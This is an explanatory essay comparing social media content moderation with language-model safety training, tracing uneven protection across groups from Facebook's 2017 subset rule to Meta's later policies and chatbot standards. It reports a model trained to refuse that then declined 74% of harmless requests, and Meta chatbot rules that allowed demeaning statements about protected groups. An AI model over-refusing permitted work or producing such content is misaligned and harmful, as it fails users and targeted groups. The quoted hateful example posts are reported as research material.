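# Content moderation history and uneven protection from harm in AI safety training

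## How platforms moderate posts and how language models are trained to refuse

In 2017, Facebook was training its content reviewers on a rule that protected "white men" from hate speech but not "black children", according to internal documents reviewed by the news organisation ProPublica. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) gives an example of a language model that refused to write stereotypes about Mexican people but listed stereotypes about French people when only the nationality in the request was changed.

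Content moderation is the process of deciding which posts a social media platform leaves up and which it removes. Safety training is the nearest counterpart for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In safety training, the developer shapes a model to decline some requests, such as one for a racist pamphlet, and answer the rest. Either process can produce uneven coverage, meaning that protection from the same kind of harm varies with the group targeted, the group speaking or the language used. Both processes have several stages, each run by different people, and gaps in protection can arise at any stage.

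### From the rulebook to the appeal

Platforms wrote their rules late and in a hurry. ProPublica found that Facebook's rulebook in 2008 was a single page, which ended with an instruction to take down "anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable". Dave Willner, who joined the content team that year and looked at about 15,000 photos a day, thought this was too loose. By the time he left in 2013, he had overseen a 15,000-word rulebook.

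The longer version defined protected characteristics, the traits for which the company forbade attacking people, as race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. It also listed kinds of attack, including slurs, curses and calls for violence. A post broke the rule only if it combined a listed kind of attack with a protected target. Facebook applied these definitions worldwide as far as it could and kept them private until April 2018. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018), Facebook said it aimed to apply the standards "consistently and fairly to all communities and cultures".

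A platform can enforce a rule only against the posts it finds. In its early years, Facebook relied on users to report them, according to its *How We Review Content* (2020). Reports depend on who sees a post and whether they complain, and over time the company gave a larger role to classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as hateful or not hateful. A classifier learns from posts that people have labelled, then gives each new post a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the post is to break a rule. The platform decides which scores lead to automatic removal, which to review by a person, and which to no action. Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, says its technology removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it.

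Human reviewers handle posts that the software misses or cannot settle. Each reviewer works through a queue, and hard cases can go to subject specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*, last updated in 2024. Facebook had 4,500 reviewers in 2017 and had just promised 7,500; Meta later reported over 15,000, working in more than 80 languages. Many are not Meta employees, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of the firms that supply them. In 2017 Facebook audited every reviewer's work weekly, though critics pointed out that reviewers had only seconds for each post.

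The last step in moderation is the appeal. In 2017 Facebook users could generally appeal only the loss of a whole profile, group or page, and those who lost a single post seldom learned which rule it had broken. Facebook widened the right to appeal in 2018. Two bodies outside the company now hear cases as well. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes rulings that bind Meta, on posts that the company allowed as well as posts that it removed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes from people and organisations in the European Union in the year to March 2026.

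In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over a growing share of enforcement and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will still make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", write the policies and train the systems, and that users can still report and appeal. Language models have already replaced about half of all requests for human review, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that employees told the Guardian some remaining teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

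According to The Decoder, Meta trains its moderation models on human reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers judged one group's posts more harshly than another's, the training data will reflect that difference, regardless of the current rules.

### From the specification to the release test

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a racist rant as fluently as a recipe. Refusals come from later training, which developers call post-training, or from software around the model.

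Like platforms, AI companies put what they want in writing. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its document a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the equivalent for the models behind ChatGPT. It ranks instructions by authority. Users and the businesses that build on the model can change the lower-level defaults, but not the rules at the top. The model should follow instructions unless they fall into a category that requires a refusal or a safer answer. Hate speech has its own entry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule in the February 2025 version against "hateful content directed at protected groups", wording that could also appear in a platform's rules.

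According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone in the company can propose a change to the specification, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The specification includes short sample exchanges that show a good and a bad reply to a difficult request, much as Facebook's training slides showed reviewers how to decide a borderline post. A reviewer can reread the rule while looking at the post, but a model has to learn the behaviour through training, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the specification.

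Developers use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to find its faults before users do. The name comes from American military exercises in which part of a force played the Soviet enemy. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises and found three types of team: chosen experts, crowd workers or event visitors, and other language models. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), all at Microsoft, describe an early exercise for which Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowd workers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The researchers see the early years of content moderation repeating themselves. The categories of concern are strikingly similar (hate speech, harassment, graphic violence, self-harm), and companies again give much of the work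 to contractors, often overseas.

Successful attacks can become training material, as can preference data, which records which of two or more replies a rater judged better. The rater may be a person or a language model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published with those models in September, confirms that the company finds workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

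Developers have several ways of turning such material into behaviour, and they usually combine them.

In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write example requests with the replies the developer wants, and training adjusts the model until it tends to reply that way. For safety, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects with proper answers.

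In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare replies, and the developer uses their comparisons to train a separate reward model. This model scores a reply by predicting how much raters would like it. The language model then produces many replies, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that score well.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses the same process, except that a language model makes most of the comparisons, judging replies against written principles. This costs far less per comparison. The result depends on how the judging model applies the principles and on which requests the developer gives it.

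Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The training objective also keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

These methods make a model tend to refuse requests that resemble the ones in training, rather than giving it a list of protected groups to look up. Only testing can show how far that tendency extends. If most of the hateful requests in the training examples concern five or six groups, the model may or may not refuse a request that attacks a seventh. OpenAI acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation and that a model can generalise in unintended ways. The company also uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the written rules before it answers,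 but describes it as helpful and not a complete solution.

Anthropic adds a further layer of filters to Claude Fable 5, using smaller AI systems to check both users' requests and the model's responses for dangerous biology. When a filter flags something, a less capable model takes over the request. Some filters are adjustable. When Khorramrouz and Levy tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, they could turn its safety filters off or set them to block only text with a high probability of being unsafe. The same model can therefore protect people differently in two products, depending on a setting users don't see.

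Developers test a model before releasing it. Anthropic's card describes separate tests for harmful requests and for benign requests on sensitive topics, using both single messages and longer conversations. It also describes tests on child safety, self-harm and political even-handedness. Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself and brought in outside testers for part of the work. OpenAI has published a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many statements in its specification as possible. Model refusals have no close equivalent to a platform's appeal process, since there is no deleted post for a board to restore. A user who is refused can rephrase the request or try another model.

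### Two ways to be wrong

Over-enforcement happens when a platform removes or penalises content that its rules allow. Facebook appears to have done this when it locked Leslie Mac, a Michigan resident, out of her account over a post that called white people's silence about public racism a form of violence. The company apologised and restored her account after a news site took up the case. Under-enforcement happens when a platform leaves up content that its rules forbid. Donald Trump's campaign posts about barring Muslim immigrants broke Facebook's written policy against calls for exclusion, according to documents that ProPublica saw, but they stayed up because Mark Zuckerberg ordered an exemption.

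Both terms measure a decision against the platform's own rules, so they miss harm that the rules allow. A reviewer in 2017 who left up a slur against black children had applied the rules correctly. A platform could therefore reduce its error rate to zero and still protect some groups less well than others.

Language models can err by over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, or by harmful compliance, in which it produces the harmful content that a request asks for. It is over-refusal, for example, when a teacher asks where a slur came from in order to explain it to a class, and the model apologizes instead of answering. These errors are defined by harm rather than by a rulebook, so anyone measuring them has to decide what counts as harmful and defend that decision. Khorramrouz and Levy use "partial refusal" for a reply that falls between the two, carrying out the request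 but adding a disclaimer or an ethical caution. The addition does little for the people under attack, since the user can delete it and keep the rest.

A company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If it lowers the score at which a classifier blocks material, it catches more harmful material but also blocks more that is innocent. Anthropic openly accepted that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters would block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". For both Fable 5.1 and another model, Claude Opus 5, it reports results on harmful requests alongside results on benign ones. An auditor needs both, because a model that refused every request containing the word "Muslim" would write no propaganda against Muslims but would also refuse to help a Muslim student who mentioned their religion when asking for help with an essay.

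### The target, the speaker and the user

These errors affect different people. Under-enforcement and harmful compliance fail the target, the person or group under attack. Over-enforcement fails the speaker, the person who writes a post. Over-refusal fails the user, the person who makes a request to a language model.

One person can hold more than one of these positions. According to Meta's guidance, a racial slur may be hate speech from one person and "a form of self-empowerment" from another. A reviewer who removes every instance of the word shields the target from abuse but also silences speakers who belong to the targeted group. Stacey Patton, a journalism professor at a historically black university, told ProPublica that Facebook deleted her posts about race roughly once a month. Her complaint was about her treatment as a speaker, so the company could not have answered it with figures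 on how much racist abuse it removed.

With language models, it is easy to confuse the group a request is about with the group the asker belongs to. Earlier studies gave the model a description of the user and checked whether it refused some kinds of user more often. Khorramrouz and Levy left out the description and varied the group named in the request. A model could pass either test and fail the other. A model also works with less information than a platform, which can look at an account and its history. OpenAI points out that a model rarely has information about a user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer.

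Platform moderation and refusal training differ most in the position of the target. A person attacked in a post may well see it and can report it, and Facebook's moderation began with such reports. A person attacked in a chatbot's reply is normally not in the conversation and will see the text only if the user publishes it elsewhere. Users see refusals and can complain about them. When a model complies with a harmful request, the user tends to be satisfied and the target tends not to know about it, so an auditor who waits for complaints will hear mostly about over-refusal.

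An auditor can examine a model's development in order. The auditor first decides what would count as even protection and what to expect based on the platforms' record. The auditor then reviews the written rules, the harms that developers look for first, the languages they cover, the raters and their preference data, and the filters. After that, the auditor tests the finished model group by group, checking how the sample and the statistics could mislead, and then examines what the company measures, publishes and repairs.

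## What even protection would mean, and what the platform record predicts

Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of requests for insults about Muslims and 80% of requests for insults about Christians. One auditor might report a 15-point gap in protection. Another might accept the difference because abuse of Muslims does more damage in the country where people use the chatbot. They disagree about what even protection means, so an auditor should choose a standard before running the test. The three main candidates are the same rule for every group, the same error rates for every group, and protection in proportion to the harm done.

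### The same rule for every group

Under this standard, which lawyers call anti-classification, a decision must not depend on which group is under attack. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) defines anti-classification as the view that any different treatment based on a protected characteristic is discriminatory. The standard is easy to check, because the answer should stay the same when a tester changes the group named in a request. It also doesn't require anyone to rank groups by how much protection they deserve. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes anti-classification as a minimal but clear attempt to reduce discrimination that comes from plain dislike of a group.

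A rule can be the same for everyone and still protect people badly. An algorithm satisfies anti-classification if it gives everybody the same decision, so a chatbot that wrote propaganda against any group on request would pass. Facebook's 2017 rule also passes, in a sense. Age was not a protected characteristic, so the rule left out both black children and white children.

### The same error rates for every group

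The best argument for comparing results is that people experience a system's errors rather than its rules. By this standard, a platform protects groups evenly if it misses the same share of attacks on each group and removes the same share of innocent posts for each. A language model does so if it complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones at the same rates across groups. An outsider can measure these rates without seeing the rulebook or the training data.

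The same rule can produce very different error rates for different groups. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook, 2021) showed this with invented figures for cancer treatment. The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical platform that removes every post with more than a 20% chance of being an attack. Among 34 posts about one group, 9 are real attacks, and the platform misses 2 of them, or 22%. Among 32 posts about another group, 7 are real attacks, and it misses 3, or 43%. The platform misses a larger share of the attacks on the second group because more of them are ambiguous and get low scores.

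Bakalar and colleagues advise against forcing such rates to match. Error rates depend partly on how many easy cases a group produces. A group that often posts "Happy birthday!" will have a low rate of wrongful removals, even if the platform wrongly removes many of its borderline posts. Harassers could also exploit a requirement for equal rates. If harassers from one group flooded a platform with obvious abuse, the platform would catch nearly all of it, and its miss rate for that group would fall. To restore equality, the platform would have to be more lenient toward their subtler posts.

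Their medical example oversimplifies the problem. Both kinds of error harm the same cancer patient, so one cut-off can be best for that patient. On a platform, one kind harms the speaker and the other harms the target, and the Facebook team accepts that somebody then has to decide whose harm counts for more.

Better software would not remove the conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves this for a closely related case. Suppose a classifier's scores mean the same thing for both groups, so that in each group about 30% of posts scoring 0.3 are attacks. Suppose also that harmless posts have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that attacks have the same average score, y. If a fraction p of the posts about a group are attacks, the average score of those posts must also be p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Two groups with different values of p can both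 satisfy this equation only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the classifier is never wrong.

An auditor of a language model can avoid part of this problem by using matched prompts, which are identical except for the group they name. The auditor chooses how many are harmful and uses the same number for every group. The fraction p is then equal by design, and no group gets more of the easy cases. Equal error rates therefore make more sense in a controlled test than in live traffic.

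### Protection in proportion to harm

The same remark can do more harm to one group than to another. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues argue that assuming a Muslim person is a terrorist does more harm than assuming the same of an atheist, because the first assumption matches a stereotype. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment. They add that relative harm is useful to know even for someone who wants both remarks removed, because moderators also decide which posts to escalate and how closely a person should review them.

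The Facebook team's method turns a judgement about harm into a cut-off. Suppose a wrongful removal does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does c units. For a post with probability p of being an attack, the expected harm is 1 − p if the platform removes it and cp if the platform leaves it up, so removal is better when p is greater than 1/(1 + c). If a missed attack is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the cut-off is 20%. If a missed attack on another group is nine times as bad, the cut-off for that group is 10%. Using both cut-offs deliberately breaks the same-rule standard, and the platform's error rates will probably differ between the groups as well.

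The answer now depends on c, and people disagree about it. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed how 16,221 Americans judged comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Shown the same comments, Asian respondents wanted 39% removed, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more than white respondents did. Some groups that wanted more removed, including women, did not rate the comments as more toxic. An auditor who asks "how harmful is this?" may therefore get a different ranking from one who asks "should this come down?"

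An audit's results also depend on how the auditor questions the model. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports that ten models handled group differences better when they had to identify the relevant differences before deciding what was fair. Its explanation is that models can often recognize such differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut.

Many people object in principle to favouring named groups. Anti-subordination, the opposing legal idea, holds that the law should break down hierarchies between groups even if that requires treating them unequally. American law has moved away from this idea, according to *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion test under which no Black firefighters would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court found that the city had improperly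 discriminated. The law on race and gender protects majorities as well as minorities, and *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that white men brought many of the landmark cases.

Those cases do not settle how a chatbot should treat insults, but the moral complaint still applies. An insulted Christian can reasonably ask why the same words count for less than they would against another group. A developer can answer part of the complaint by basing extra protection on features of the attack, such as a call for violence, whoever the target is. Groups would still end up with different levels of protection, so this will not satisfy everyone. Developers also have a commercial reason to care, because in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the federal government would contract only for models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral".

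Error rates on matched prompts are the practical starting point for an audit because they require the fewest assumptions about harm. The auditor can then argue openly about which gaps in those rates would be justified by a difference in harm.

### The argument that platform failures will recur

Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming to early content moderation because similar people make the decisions in both, under similar pressures. Many platforms first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content. Those companies often underestimated the harm to women, to marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and to people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. OpenAI has described its red-teaming as starting with a hypothesis about which areas carry the highest risk, then testing and adjusting. A team is unlikely to include a harm in that initial hypothesis if none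 of its members has encountered it.

The commercial pressures on AI companies also look similar to those on platforms. The first company to make its chatbot predictable could win much of the market, and companies have little incentive to publish what their red teams miss. Employees who notice a gap may be unable to discuss it publicly without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Under these pressures, companies have little reason to spend safety money on a small group with few customers and little press coverage. However, the essay offers observations, not a new study, so its parallels need checking.

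Some evidence suggests that content moderation and AI safety share staff. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the industry's name for moderation work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. One worked at a social media platform, on a team of four that checked AI-generated comments against a fixed list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Asked whom they were trying to protect, interviewees gave vague answers that ranged from teenagers to "only consumers". The sample is small and may not reflect American companies.

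Shared vendors are easier to document. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* describes how OpenAI copied companies like Facebook by training a detector on labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya. Sama also had a $3.9 million contract to moderate content for Facebook, according to BigDATAwire. In April 2026 The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that Covalen, a Dublin company that works for Meta, had put 720 jobs at risk, including more than 500 in AI annotation and others in content moderation. Tech Policy Press' *The evolving trust and safety vendor ecosystem* reports that labelling for machine learning is a growing business for moderation firms such as TaskUs.

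The fact that companies use the same vendor does not prove that they share the same mistakes, because each client writes its own instructions. The evidence for shared datasets is even weaker. OpenAI paid Sama for new labels, and the clearest case of old moderation decisions being used to train a language model is at Meta, which used them for its own moderation systems.

### Where the comparison breaks down

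Facebook's rule protected only the groups on its list, but safety training can also protect groups left out of the training data. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) left Native Americans out of a small model's training data, and the share of harmful requests about them that the model did not fulfil still rose from 32% to 73%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse harmful political requests cut its unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests from 26% to 0.1%. However, the model also refused 74% of the harmless requests in a standard test of over-refusal, up from 2%, so some of the apparent improvement in recognising harm may only be a greater tendency to refuse.

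Developers can also correct a model faster than a platform can retrain thousands of reviewers. *DART* (2026) describes a training method that made a model's output less toxic for all seven groups in a hate speech test. Toxicity fell most for Muslims, immigrants and trans people, who often face more hate speech online. But developers can also change protection without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, and in September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, both without an announcement from OpenAI.

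A platform judges posts that other people have written, but a language model produces the text itself, so a refusal can prevent an attack from being written. But as Dai and colleagues point out, no human moderator reviews a hard case while the model is answering. The difference between platforms and models mostly helps auditors, because anyone with access to a model can send it the same request about a hundred groups, while someone studying a platform has to find comparable posts.

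A developer can also test for attacks on a group that has never complained, without waiting for user reports. This would help people who distrust the company or do not know how to report abuse. It is unclear whether developers do this. Gillespie and colleagues say that user complaints and critical press coverage have driven red-teaming too, and ChatGPT's feedback menu lets users report that the model "Refused when it shouldn't have".

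### Five predictions

The platform record cannot show that any particular model protects people unevenly, but it suggests where to look. A test could show that any of these predictions is wrong, provided it is large enough to detect a gap that matters.

1. Groups outside the listed categories, or defined by a combination of traits, get less protection. *SoK* (2022), a review of moderation research, warns that narrow hate speech rules can end up protecting powerful groups. The prediction fails if matched prompts produce defence rates for unlisted and combined groups, such as homeless people or black children, that are as high as those for listed groups. Weak protection for disabled people, which Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found in an audit of 21 models, would not confirm it. Facebook's list included serious disability, so that gap suggests that a place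 on a list is not enough.

2. Harms that are frequent or easily counted get more attention than severe, rarer ones. A company that counts removals gets credit for catching common insults, a bias that Facebook later tried to correct with its "worst of the worst" project. The prediction fails if developers' tests and training examples give severe, rare attacks on groups at least as much weight as common ones. Across all types of harm it may already be wrong, since Gillespie and colleagues complain that many red teams worry more about existential risks than about present harms.

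3. Protection falls where a language has few staff and tools. Researchers have linked Facebook's failure to remove posts against the Rohingya in Myanmar to a lack of hiring and resources for smaller languages. The prediction fails if equally harmful requests, written by native speakers, meet the same defence rate in Burmese as in English, without more over-refusal. Models can carry some of what they learn from one language to another, so this prediction has a real chance of failing.

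4. Raters who do not share a group's speech mislabel it. In simulations by Chen and Lee, moderation removed only 11–14% of the toxicity that Black users perceived, even when the moderators matched the American population. That result reflects disagreement about what should come down, which is different from misunderstanding a dialect. The prediction fails if raters from inside and outside a group, applying the same written rule to that group's speech, make equally many errors when checked against experts who know both the rule and the dialect.

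5. Gaps persist where results are not broken down by group. Bakalar and colleagues admit that they sometimes could not check particular groups, because platforms rarely record a user's race, religion or sexual orientation. Model developers have less excuse, since a test prompt can name the group. The prediction fails if gaps close as quickly, from one model version to the next, at developers that track only overall scores as at those that track each group. The comparison needs both kinds of developer: Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits changed little across generations of the same model family, so a gap could persist for reasons unrelated to reporting.

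## Checking the written rules: which groups are named and which fall between categories

After a terrorist attack in London in June 2017, the Louisiana congressman Clay Higgins called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims in a Facebook post that included the words "Kill them all." Facebook's reviewers left it up. The previous month, the poet and Black Lives Matter activist Didi Delgado had written that all white people are racist. Facebook deleted her post and disabled her account for seven days. Angwin and Grassegger (2017), in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, traced both outcomes to one rule in the company's training documents.

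### The subset rule

One Facebook training slide listed female drivers, black children and white men. Reviewers had to pick the group that the company protected from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men.

To apply the rule, a reviewer checked each trait in a group's description against the company's list of protected characteristics. A group counted as protected only if all its traits were on the list. If any trait was missing, the group was a "subset", and users had much more freedom to attack it.

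| Group | First trait | Second trait | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race: on the list | Sex: on the list | Protected |
| Black children | Race: on the list | Age: not on the list | Unprotected subset |
| Female drivers | Sex: on the list | Driving: not on the list | Unprotected subset |
| "Radicalized" Muslims | Religion: on the list | Radicalism: not on the list | Unprotected subset |

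Facebook's rule worked like a logical "and", protecting a group only if every trait that defined it was protected. Adding a trait to a protected group could therefore remove its protection but never strengthen it. Facebook would delete a curse aimed at black people but allow the same curse aimed at black children, so anyone who knew the rule could get around it by adding a word.

An "or" rule, under which one listed trait is enough, would have covered both black children and female drivers. It would also have covered white supremacists, since race is part of the description, and Muslims who had committed terrorist attacks. The 2017 rule let people condemn such groups, and Facebook could have kept that freedom under an "or" rule by making an exception for groups defined by what they have done. Meta's current rules, *Hateful Conduct*, make a similar exception for groups described as having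 carried out violent or sexual crimes.

Facebook seems to have based the rule on an unrepresentative example. A person familiar with the decision told Angwin and Grassegger that subgroups such as female drivers had not seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech. That reasoning is plausible for female drivers but much weaker for black children, who fell under the same rule. Jud Hoffman, Dave Willner's boss when Willner was developing the rulebook, said the team started from the company's mission of openness. It also drew on John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be restricted only to prevent harm to others. Willner called the approach "more utilitarian than we are used to in our justice system", because reviewers made many millions of decisions a day.

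Facebook also wanted one rule for the whole world. Blocking a post in a single country works badly on a social network because friends elsewhere still see it, which leaves gaps in the conversation. Monika Bickert, the company's head of global policy management, conceded that its policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes", which she attributed to how widely people around the world differ on what is acceptable to share. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, objected that a colour-blind rule would "protect the people who least need it" at the expense of those who need it most.

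Bickert and Citron argued mainly about whether every race should get the same protection. That does not settle the subset question, because a worldwide rule that treated all races alike could still have protected black children if Facebook had written "or" instead of "and".

The subset rule could also help powerful speakers. One person close to Facebook's decisions said that, apart from Mark Zuckerberg's exemption, the rule may have helped Donald Trump's posts about barring Muslims, because a reviewer could read the posts as attacking Muslim immigrants rather than Muslims in general.

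### Partial protection for migrants

Facebook put migrants in a separate category, "quasi-protected", after large numbers of Syrians began arriving in Europe. Reviewers removed calls for violence against migrants and dehumanising generalisations about them, but allowed calls to exclude them and degrading remarks that fell short of dehumanising. According to the documents, the part of speech could decide whether an insult was allowed, so a user could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth".

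Facebook responded to the first report by adding age to its protected characteristics, according to ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*. This protected Black children, because race and age were now both listed. But Facebook still protected a group only if every trait defining it was listed, so the rules still allowed attacks on poor children, beautiful women and Indian taxi drivers.

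Meta has since moved part of the way towards an "or" rule. Age now counts only when it appears with another protected characteristic, so the policy covers black children but not old people in general. Unlisted traits such as occupation get "some protections" on the same condition, which should help Indian taxi drivers, although Meta does not specify how much. The list of protected characteristics now also includes caste, and a disability no longer has to be serious to count.

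### Protections that Meta withdrew

In January 2025 Meta weakened protections for several groups already named in its rules. Joel Kaplan, its head of global policy, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they could say "on TV or the floor of Congress". Zuckerberg cited "recent elections" as a catalyst, according to Fortune (2025). Meta also deleted the statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" from its policy rationale.

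Meta's policy has two tiers. Tier 1 covers the most severe attacks, such as comparing people to insects or calling them murderers. Tier 2 covers insults, calls for exclusion and some kinds of cursing. Only Tier 1 applies to migrants, so Meta can allow an attack on them by moving it to Tier 2, without mentioning migrants. It moved accusations of less serious crimes in this way. Users can now assert that most migrants are thieves, according to the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025).

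Meta also downgraded comparisons with filth. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) describes training materials that mark hypothetical posts "Allow" or "Remove". One post marked "Allow" calls immigrants "grubby, filthy pieces of shit". The old distinction between "filthy" and "filth" was strange, but it gave migrants slightly more protection than the new rules do.

Some of the leaked examples look like a new version of the subset rule. Meta told reviewers to remove "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on" but allow "Mexican immigrants are trash!" National origin and ethnicity are both protected characteristics, but adding "immigrants" seems to cancel the protection. Individual examples need some caution, though, because The Intercept found several of them contradictory, and Meta later said it had mislabeled one about a photograph of a 17-year-old girl.

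A listed group can also lack protection from a particular attack. Meta generally forbids users from calling protected groups mentally ill, but makes an exception for allegations based on gender or sexual orientation. In the leaked examples, Meta removes "Lesbians are so stupid" but allows "Trans people are mentally ill". Meta justifies the exception by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality".

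The Oversight Board asked Meta to drop the word "transgenderism", arguing that Meta must frame its rules neutrally for them to be legitimate. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, a page it has updated since 2024, Meta replied that a clear explanation may sometimes require language some people find offensive. The word is still in the policy, and The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning* reported that the company was still "assessing feasibility" in March 2026.

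Critics dispute that the new rules are more neutral than the old ones. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who studies content moderation, told The Intercept that this claim was "a farce and a lie". Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also called the changes political, though she has often criticised Meta for removing too much. For an auditor, the important difference from 2017 is that Meta made these gaps on purpose.

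An auditor can also ask whether anyone examined the effects on each group before the rules changed. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, an April 2025 statement on 11 cases, the Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing about any prior human rights review. Meta answered that it had assessed the risks beforehand and considered safeguards such as user reports. It did not firmly commit to the public updates the Board wanted every six months.

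### All, most or some

A clause in Tier 1 exempts attacks on less than half of any listed group, so a user may write that some migrants are rapists but not that most of them are. Many posts don't specify a proportion. In unpublished internal guidance, Meta advises reviewers to leave a post up when the proportion is unclear.

The clause decided a German case from before the European elections of June 2024, in which a Facebook page posted an image telling people to stop coming to Germany because the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta left the post up because it found the meaning unclear. A majority of the Oversight Board read it as an attack on immigrants in general and ordered its removal. The majority also wanted Meta to reverse the presumption, so that a user who meant only some immigrants would have to write "some". A minority thought this would burden users too much,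 and saw the post as a contribution to a legitimate election debate.

Meta refused to reverse the presumption, arguing that the change would probably restrict legitimate speech. It gave this reply in a June 2025 update to *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle*, a page it opened in 2024. Its concern is reasonable, since people do discuss crime by some members of a group. But people rarely specify how many members of a group a stereotype applies to. "Immigrants are criminals" is a more natural sentence than "most immigrants are criminals", so the outcome of many important cases probably depends on the presumption.

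The disagreement continued in September 2026, when the Oversight Board decided *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a case about an AI-generated video that shows a Scottish councillor welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women". Meta took this to refer to some refugees, while the Board's majority took it to refer to all refugees and ordered Meta to remove the video. A minority thought the video targeted the politician's supposed views. Two days before that decision, in *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026), the Board had announced another migration case, about a post on African immigrants filling Ukraine's labour shortage.

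The Board's standard may also be changing. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board appears to be growing more tolerant of harmful or discriminatory speech. An auditor can use the Board's decisions to find ambiguous rules, but should be careful about treating them as a fixed measure of a fair rule.

### The rules for chatbots

Meta wrote separate rules for its chatbots. Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) disclosed an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. According to Reuters, the document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the products. A gap in the document could therefore lead directly to a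 gap in the training data.

The standards banned hate speech but let the chatbot "create statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". Jeff Horwitz reported in the Reuters story that one example of an acceptable answer was a paragraph arguing that black people are "dumber than white people".

Meta's rules for users were stricter. They forbid unsupported comparisons of the inherent intelligence of protected groups, and the leaked training materials list "White people are more intelligent than black people" as a post to remove. Users can apparently get around this by citing supposed evidence. Without such evidence, Meta would have let its chatbot write something its users could not post, though one would expect a company to hold its own product to the higher standard. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that the passage on race and intelligence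 puzzled her because producing such material is different from letting a user post it.

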